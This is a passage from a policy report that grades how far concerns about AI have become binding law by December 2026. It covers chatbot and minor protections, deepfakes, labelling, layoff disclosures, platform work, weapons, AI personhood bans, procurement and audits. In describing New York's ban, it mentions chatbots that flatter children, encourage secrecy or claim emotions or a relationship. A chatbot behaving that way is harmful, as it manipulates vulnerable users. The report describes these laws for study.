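| Minors | Duties apply if the operator knows the user is a minor | Operators must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |

In California, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the bot is not human and that they should take a break. They must take reasonable steps to keep the bot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Colorado goes further on professional advice by barring bots from posing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers.

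Both approaches to age have drawbacks. If duties apply only when an operator knows a user's age, the operator has a reason not to find out. Estimating age means collecting more data about everyone, including adults. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and would fail for chatbots too. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls, however, mainly help when parents know their child uses a chatbot.

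Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a self-harm protocol, and all but New York's and Rhode Island's impose extra duties towards minors. At least eight states have laws on mental health chatbots. Only Rhode Island has both kinds of law, so at least 19 states regulate one or the other. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, most of which have not become law.

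New York and California then added stricter laws, which did not change the count. In September California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. On 28 October New York's governor signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from January. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), these include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the bot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Penalties can include shutting the chatbot down. New York has moved from requiring warnings about artificial relationships to banning some of the techniques that create them, which is much closer to what worried Bossmann.

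The definitions are open to dispute. A law that covers only products marketed as companions would miss ChatGPT, which Raine used and which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

Older consumer protection law also covers some of these issues. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. The states have only asked a court to apply a rule, so the lawsuit does not yet justify a 4.

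### Free-speech objections and the courts

American courts are suspicious of most rules about the content of images or text, because the First Amendment protects even false or offensive speech. Opponents of these laws mostly argue that a ban covers too much lawful speech or that a mandatory label forces people to say something.

xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's nudification ban relies on the first argument. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt and thinks nudify apps deserve to be shunned, nevertheless called the law "ridiculously overbroad" (Masnick (2026)). The Justice Department supported xAI's challenge, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. An appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October, four weeks after the district judge had refused to suspend it, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring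 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. While that order lasts, Minnesota's ban is at grade 2 instead of 3.

The European ban seems to have been written with a similar objection in mind. Its preamble defends the ban as a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. European courts have not yet had time to test this reasoning.

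Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object mainly to its procedure, not its aim. Platforms are immune from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith, but risk a large penalty if they leave up an unlawful one. The act has no penalty for false reports, and its 48-hour limit makes careful review harder. A cautious platform would therefore remove nearly everything people report, perhaps including journalism or lawful pornography.

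Labelling requirements have also fared poorly in court when they apply to political speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The law required the label's text to be as large as any other text in the video, and the judge noted that this would fill the whole screen. A hidden mark is easier to defend in court because it does not change what the audience sees.

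Laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are machines may be safer from legal challenge, since this is a plain fact about a product, and courts usually allow governments to make sellers state uncontroversial facts. Requiring companies to display contested health claims is riskier. In Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, a trade group argues that New York cannot make platforms display mental health warnings, and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

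New York's ban on flattery raises a harder problem because it regulates what a bot may say. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case declined to hold at that early stage that it was, and the case settled before anyone could appeal the point.

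### Grades as of December 2026

| Item | Main rule | Grade | Match and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | AI Act Article 5 | 3 | On neither short list; AI systems in the EU. The American removal duty is also at 3 |
| Labelling synthetic content | China's labelling measures | 3, or 4 if we count penalties that platforms imposed | On neither short list; Article 50 of the AI Act is at 3 |
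| Bots that pass for people | AI Act Article 50 and SB 243 | 3 | Close on disclosure |
| Dependence and addiction | SB 243 | 3 | Loose; break reminders for minors. New York's ban on specific features is at 2 |
| Response to self-harm | SB 243 | 3 | On neither short list; companion chatbots |

Labelling has an alternative grade because China's internet regulator announced in February 2026 that more than 13,000 accounts had been penalised over unlabelled AI content. Platforms imposed these penalties under official pressure, so a strict grader would not count them as state enforcement.

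## Jobs, inequality, environment, weapons, team diversity and the welfare of AI

Unemployment and inequality came first and second on Bossmann's 2016 list, but they have led to far less law than bias or security. Legislators who have dealt with AI's effect on jobs have mostly required employers to disclose it. Environmental harm, economic harm and AI welfare are among the risks that the fewest American policy documents cover, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Robot rights, ninth on Bossmann's list, led to statutes in four states, all of which deny AI legal personhood.

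### Layoff notices

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires American employers with 100 or more employees to give workers notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Some states have stricter versions. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* explains that New York's covers employers with 50 or more full-time employees if they lay off at least 25 people who make up a third of a site's workforce, or 250 people in total.

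New York was the first state to use WARN layoff notices to track AI. Since March 2025, its form has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) notes that employers must answer the question but that their other obligations are unchanged.

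In the first year, no employer ticked the box. More than 160 companies had filed notices by February 2026, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI (HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026)). The National Law Review suggested that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or employers were not reporting it.

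Underreporting is probably at least part of the answer. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the reasons companies give for announced job cuts, attributed 54,694 American cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393, or 21% of the total, in the same period of 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). It would be surprising if none of the 2025 cuts were in New York. But a company can give investors and the state different answers without lying. Its chief executive may credit AI for the layoffs, while the lawyer who fills in the state's form decides that they had several causes. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney, told Newsweek that until there is clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

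Connecticut put a similar duty into a statute, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, an employer that sends the state a federal layoff notice must disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI "or another technological change". Unless the state's form separates the two, a company that replaces clerks with a chatbot could give the same answer as one that installs a faster conveyor belt. The employer reports this to the Labor Department, not to the workers, and the section has no penalty of its own, so a strict grader could score it 1. New York's question has more force because knowingly filing a false statement with a public office is a crime there.

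California's version will be stronger. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, adding AI disclosures to the state's layoff law without changing its thresholds, notice period or penalties. From July 2027, employers will have to tell affected employees if AI is responsible for their layoffs, and the state will publish a quarterly summary.

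None of these laws makes it harder to replace someone with a machine. Legislators designed layoff notices to give workers time to look for another job and officials time to help them. An employer that gives proper notice can dismiss all the workers covered, whatever it discloses about AI. To limit such layoffs, a legislature would have to decide which kinds of automation are acceptable and find a way to prove that AI caused a particular dismissal.

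The notices also miss much of the job loss. A New York company with 300 employees at one site could dismiss 60 people from across its departments without filing one, because 60 is less than a third. A company that stops hiring doesn't have to file one either. The state's AI Labor Information Act would fill some of these gaps by requiring larger employers to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The legislature passed the bill in 2026, but in late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). A bipartisan Senate bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs, but it has not become law.

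The rules that most limit job loss are in general labour law and union contracts. They were not written for AI, but they constrain employers more than any of the new disclosure laws. EU law has long required employers to consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid collective redundancies. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration case in which a company had dismissed a map data worker after automating the work with AI. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances, but the arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and did not qualify. In the United States, the current contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts prohibits fully automated equipment.

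### Software as the boss

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026)). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people, a practice known as algorithmic management. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives these workers the right to be informed about the automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also covers decisions that people make with the help of software, which Article 22 of the GDPR mostly does not.

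The most contested part of the directive concerns employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The negotiations took nearly three years. In the final vote, no government opposed the directive and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's personal blog post *Zero for 27* (2026).

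An EU directive takes effect through national laws, which for this one governments had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only four did, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), and unions warned that some of the others planned to weaken existing protections. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December. The fourth country was apparently Lithuania, based on a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The Commission can take late governments to court, and they risk fines, but a courier in one of the other 23 countries cannot usually enforce the directive against a private platform. The directive is therefore at 3 at most in four countries, while in the rest it binds the government but not yet the platform.

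Human review of dismissals already scored a 4 in this sector because of the Amsterdam ruling on Uber drivers. But the directive does not protect the number of jobs. A platform could close a thousand accounts if a human made each decision, or it could replace its drivers with self-driving cars.

### Who gets the wealth

To illustrate inequality, the World Economic Forum article compared the three biggest companies in Silicon Valley with the three biggest in Detroit. In 2014 the two groups had about the same revenue, but the Silicon Valley companies had a tenth as many employees.

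Governments have written this concern into principles, such as the OECD's first AI principle, inclusive growth, but have not turned it into duties for AI companies. The European Parliament considered a tax on robots in 2017 and voted it down. Ordinary taxes on profits and capital gains still apply to the owners of AI companies, but the rates are no higher for money made from AI.

The presumption of employment in the Platform Work Directive comes closest to an exception. Simet and Bacciarelli note that many platform workers earn less than the minimum wage and have no sick pay or injury insurance. Reclassifying them as employees would move some money from the platforms to the workers. However, the directive applies to people managed by software, while Bossmann was mostly worried about people replaced by it. Inequality therefore stays at 1.

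### Environment and team diversity

Article 95 of the AI Act covers the environment and the diversity of development teams, but only as subjects for voluntary codes of conduct. It requires the AI Office and the member states to help companies draw up these codes. Its suggestions for the codes include assessing and minimising the environmental impact of AI systems, for example through energy-efficient programming, and setting up "inclusive and diverse development teams".

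Article 95 requires officials to encourage and facilitate the codes, but companies do not have to sign them. A grader could easily overrate the article because it is in the operative text, unlike the recital on environmental well-being.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act and an annex have required makers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Makers that do not know the figure can estimate it from the computing power they used. They must give the documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. Most open-source models are exempt.

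The duty is purely procedural and sets no limit on energy use. If a company trained a model on 10,000 chips for 12 days, and each chip accounted for one kilowatt including cooling, the training would use about 2,900 megawatt-hours. The company would comply by recording that figure, even if it were ten times higher. The 2024 text of the Act did require the Commission to review by August 2028 whether binding measures on energy efficiency were needed.

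Energy law goes further than AI law on the environment. EU rules adopted in 2023 and 2024 require larger data centres to report their energy and water use. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 also limits how much extra energy a data centre may use for cooling and other overheads, which is an outcome duty. But an efficient data centre can still use a great deal of electricity, and the rules apply equally whether or not its servers run AI.

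Team diversity was O'Reilly's fourth question, and the only one of the thirteen that stayed at grade 1. It would be hard to write as a rule because it covers ways of thinking, which an inspector cannot count, as well as opinions and backgrounds. A regulator could count women or members of ethnic minorities, but in the United States an employer that chose staff by sex or race to improve the count would usually be breaking discrimination law. American policy has also become more hostile to diversity programmes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make federal contractors certify that they run no illegal ones.

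Deon's version of the item, which is about consulting the people a project affects, has come somewhat closer to becoming a binding rule. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation writing an impact assessment to seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". The AI Act also requires the European Commission to ensure fair gender and geographical representation on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

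### Autonomous weapons

Bossmann mentioned autonomous weapons only in passing, under security, but the Asilomar principles of 2017 included one against an arms race in them. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Under the EU's treaties, national security is each member state's responsibility, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for weapons. The exclusion ends if someone uses the same system for a civilian purpose. If a company sells image recognition to both an army and a police force, the police version would have to meet the Act's requirements.

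The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often think it does. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

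The directive binds the department's staff, but outsiders cannot enforce it and the department can rewrite it. Since the end of 2023, a statute has required the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing it. As with layoffs, the law requires disclosure but sets no limit.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. An expert group has a mandate to work out elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but any treaty would still need negotiation and ratification. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The General Assembly, which can decide by majority, has passed several non-binding resolutions on the subject by wide margins. The United States and Russia both voted against one in late 2025.

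Autonomous weapons are still subject to the general laws of war, which prohibit attacks on civilians with any weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be illegal before they adopt it. This binding procedural duty could justify a 3, but the United States never ratified the protocol, and the check does not require human control.

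### Laws against AI personhood

In a non-binding request in 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Parliament later dropped the idea.

Some American states have since moved in the opposite direction by barring AI from legal personhood. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including a corporation. Idaho barred AI in 2022, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the sponsors were mainly concerned about rights for nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota followed in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023)) and Utah in 2024. Utah's law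 applies to courts, legislatures and other public bodies (Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*).

Tennessee's ban, which became law in April 2026, is specifically about machines. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. It passed the House by 93 to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy. The sponsors cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, and attempts to run chatbots for public office (Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026)).

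*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording and almost no organised opposition. Some of the newer bills, in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, go further and would declare that AI is not sentient. Wisconsin's would also have stopped AI systems from marrying. Most sponsors seem to be Republicans, but a Democrat in Kentucky announced a bill in September that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

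The four existing laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person without the legislature's approval.

Supporters of the bans worry that companies could blame their products for harm, or that an AI system with property rights could accumulate wealth and power. A company could also create millions of copies of a system, which would be a serious problem if each had a vote. Critics reply that legislators could ban AI voting or marriage without ruling out every kind of legal status. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI could be easier to hold accountable if it could own property and make contracts. Fines can deter corporations even though corporations are not conscious, and they might also deter an AI agent that needs money for its goals, though nobody has yet shown that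 they would.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that every such law closes the question permanently. This claim is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal a statute, as Colorado did with its 2024 act. The criticism is more convincing about consciousness, which a vote cannot settle, but the four laws already in force deal with legal personhood and do not say whether AI is conscious.

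Only voluntary commitments cover AI welfare. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models after retiring them, partly in case the models' interests matter morally.

### Why these items stayed soft

One explanation is that no agency was in charge. This fits AI welfare, and it fits autonomous weapons, since no international body can impose rules on the major military powers. It does not fit jobs, because labour departments already collect layoff notices and could have enforced something stronger. Environmental and equality agencies also existed long before the checklists.

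Diffuse harm explains more about the rules on jobs. A worker who loses an account or receives a layoff notice knows who made the decision, but a graduate whom nobody hires cannot tell whether AI was the reason and has no particular company to complain about. The existing duties cover dismissals and mass layoffs, where the victims are identifiable. This explanation also fits carbon emissions, but not weapons, whose victims are often easy to identify.

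Conflict over who pays is clearest in the Platform Work Directive, where employee status would cost the platforms money. It may also explain why employers' duties on layoffs only require disclosure, which costs them very little. The lack of a binding rule on team diversity is harder to explain this way, because voluntary codes already recommend diversity and a duty to report on a team's composition would be cheap.

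Other areas of law may also already cover the problem. Unemployment benefits do not depend on why someone lost a job, and limits on a data centre's energy use need not mention AI. This is probably the best explanation for why there are few AI-specific rules on the environment, and much of the explanation for jobs. It also means that searching only AI statutes will underestimate how much law applies. But it explains little about inequality, because existing taxes were not designed for an economy in which companies need far fewer workers.

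### Grades as of December 2026

The scale has no grade for a law that rejects what a list raised, so the personhood bans appear only in the last column.

| Item | Main rule | Grade | Match and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | New York's layoff form | 3, or 4 if we count Beijing's dismissal case | Loose; disclosure of mass layoffs |
| Inequality | OECD AI Principles | 1 | Loose; the Platform Work Directive helps some workers |
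| Algorithmic management | GDPR Article 22, applied to Uber | 4 | On neither short list; the Platform Work Directive is broader but at 3 in four countries at most |
| Environment | AI Act Article 53 | 3 | On neither short list; energy records for general-purpose models |
| Team diversity | AI Act Article 95 | 1 | Close, but voluntary |
| Autonomous weapons | Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | 1, or 3 if we count internal orders or the duty to review new weapons | Partial; human judgment, but no ban |
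| Robot rights | Voluntary steps by developers | 1 | Loose; four states have applicable laws against AI personhood |

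## Procurement terms, standards and audits

Customers can contractually require a software company to test for bias, even in a place with no AI law. Insurers can have a similar effect by asking about tests before they sell a policy, and auditors can do so by withholding a certificate that customers want to see. Governments are the easiest customers to study because they usually publish their terms.

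### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes, or helps officials make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights or interests, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020.

Before a system goes live, the department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The scoring has three steps:

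1. Add up the risk points.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they reach 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, subtract 15% from the risk score.
3. Divide the result by 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The level determines what the department must do. These are the main requirements in the 2023 text, which the government has since amended:

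| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice | None | In plain language | Notice and published details | Notice and published details |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | By a human | By a human |
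| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
| Approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 15% deduction can change which requirements apply to a project. A project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. If it earns enough mitigation points for the deduction, its score falls to 48%, which is Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision.

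The directive binds departments directly and vendors through their contracts. A department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors.

### One system through the scoring

Canada's employment insurance programme generates about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate benefits, and many of them change nothing. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims with no predicted change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

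| Part of the form | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | 2 | Service would be slow without the model |
| Type of decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 2 for partial automation, and 1 each for seven answers such as "reversible" and "little to no impact" |
| Data | 18 | 6 for personal information, 4 for using several sources, 4 for links to other systems, and 4 for smaller items |
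| Total | 30 | |

The model also received 29 mitigation points, too few for a deduction. It was rated Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review, give notice or have a human make the decision. The department used an earlier version of the form, but 30 points would be only 18% of the current maximum.

Some of the department's answers are questionable. It said that people claiming unemployment benefits were not particularly vulnerable and that the effect on their economic interests would be minimal. It also reported that the model correctly identified claims with no change 90% of the time, and that the worst mistake would be closing a claim when the benefit should have gone up. If the 90% figure means that one in ten closed claims is wrong, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Officers spot-check closed claims at random and recalculate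 if someone asks, but people who never received a notice have little reason to ask.

The department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including three about why the effects on people would be small or brief. The repetition did not affect the score, because written explanations earn no points. Under the form's current instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a lack of information can make a system look less risky.

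### What reviews found about compliance

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies), a staff report for consultation, found that departments had published only five assessments since 2019. It suggested that the pandemic had diverted staff, that the directive did not cover older systems, and that some departments might not have known about it. The number grew slowly. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, counted 18, and the World Privacy Forum counted 22 by August 2024.

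The possible consequences of breaking the directive range from extra training to financial penalties for the officials responsible. At the time of the third review, the secretariat had not disciplined anyone. The directive did not then protect the government's own employees and job applicants, although journalists had found departments using AI in hiring. It also did not require departments to publish their expert reviews, but the 2023 text required them to publish at least a summary before launch.

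In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. The directive had been in effect for more than five years, but the secretariat was still working out how to check whether departments were following it. The review proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming that each system met the requirements. It also proposed dropping the duty to release custom source code.

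### American purchasing terms under two presidents

In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. They covered "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits, and "safety-impacting" AI, such as software that controls a dam. Agencies had to adopt minimum practices for these systems by December 2024 or stop using them. The memorandum on buying AI began to apply to new solicitations on 23 March 2025. The Trump administration replaced both memoranda on 3 April.

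The replacements merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. In December 2025 OMB added a third memorandum, which covers the large language models that agencies buy.

| Check | 2024 memoranda | April 2025 memoranda | December 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Agencies can ask for the vendor's results |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | A channel for users' complaints |
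| Human oversight and training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appeals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Dropped | No |
| Bias | Find and reduce discrimination between groups | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers civil rights | Political slant |

The new administration kept most of the checks on how a system works. It dropped the rights to learn about an automated decision and to avoid it, and the separate duty to look for discrimination.

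The meaning of "bias" also changed. The executive order behind the December memorandum, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). A developer that adjusted its model to treat groups more equally might have been following the 2024 policy, but could now have to explain the adjustment to a federal customer.

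*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. NIST's 2024 profile listed confidently stated falsehoods as a risk, and this principle makes addressing that risk a contract term. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them, so a vendor can keep some judgments if it discloses them.

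Both principles read like outcome duties, but the minimum evidence is procedural. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of tests with paired prompts, in which a tester might request a poem about a politician from each party and compare the two. They can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another country's rules, which could include the EU's AI Act. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

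The terms are enforceable because agencies must describe them as material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The False Claims Act also lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment.

The terms also have limits. Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained them. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

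### How one department combined the two kinds of bias

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out how the department's contracting officers should apply the December memorandum. It covers more than political neutrality. Before asking for bids, the department must assess a system's effects on civil rights and privacy, its security, its need for bias testing and explanations, and how humans will oversee it. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. High-impact systems need written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, as well as legal and cybersecurity reviews.

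The letter defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and mentions the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. That is close to the older meaning, so the letter still covers O'Reilly's question about fairness across user groups, even though it carries out an order against "woke AI". A vendor could reasonably ask which kind of bias its plan should cover, and the safest plan would cover both.

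The letter's contract clause on the two principles also binds subcontractors at every tier, so a small firm could owe these duties without dealing with the government. But the letter applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, it also excludes the management contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

### Certificates, legal defences and insurance

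Private buyers can use a standard instead of writing their own terms. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. To meet it, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, and check its own performance. An outside body can then certify the organisation, usually for three years with a yearly check. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer can require certification in a contract. Microsoft, for example, asks for it from some suppliers whose AI it considers sensitive. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so certified organisations are not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

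Some states encourage companies to follow voluntary standards by offering them a legal defence. Texas's AI act, which has applied since January 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Following the NIST framework is still voluntary, so it stays at grade 1, but ignoring it has become riskier.

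Colorado's 2024 act offered a similar defence, but the state repealed the act before it applied. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) attributes the defence to the replacement act. The article also lists risk management programmes and impact assessments among the new act's requirements, though the legislature dropped both, so Mills probably confused the two acts.

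Insurers can apply pressure by refusing to cover AI or by requiring customers to take precautions as a condition of cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Armilla, a company backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring a business against the system's poor performance.

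An insurer's checklist can bind a customer, as has happened in cybersecurity. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that falsely told an insurer it had tested its AI for bias could lose its cover in the same way. The market for AI cover is still small, however, and insurers have few past claims to help them learn which checks prevent losses.

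### What an auditor certifies

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management process. A hospital that buys diagnostic software from a certified company knows that the company has procedures for assessing risk, but not how often the software misses a tumour. The company could set a low accuracy target, meet it and keep the certificate. To learn how well the software works, the hospital would need someone to test it on patients like its own and retest it after each major update.

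Buyers need more precise language than most checklists supply. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 frameworks and found that different people used terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for different actions. A contract that requires only "red teaming" might get the buyer a month of work by outside specialists or an afternoon of work by the vendor's own staff.

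The EU's Digital Services Act has produced some of the best evidence on audits. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services, including their recommendation algorithms, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations, or why it will not.

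Most of the first audit reports, published in late 2024, recorded at least one failure, so the auditors did not approve everything their clients did. But some reports gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which left out some of the most serious questions. The auditors judged whether platforms had met their legal obligations, not whether an algorithm harms its users.

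The audits probably contributed little to the Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared.

### Whether audits reward paperwork

Critics argue that audits encourage organisations to produce documents instead of safer products. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described many audits as "rituals of verification", in which auditors examine an organisation's internal controls more than its work. The Canadian assessment with one paragraph pasted into six answers is a small example. New York's bias audits have a related weakness, since an employer can comply with the law whatever the audit finds. Clients usually pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again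 has a reason to be lenient.

The main reply comes from Patil and his co-authors, who argued that a team that fills in a checklist has at least gone on record. Regulators have used such records, and their absence, under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a scheme that paid users to watch videos without first assessing its risks. TikTok agreed that August to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently. Proving that the scheme was addictive would have taken much longer than showing that the company had not assessed its risks beforehand. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had based its risk assessment on general industry information instead of details about its own site.

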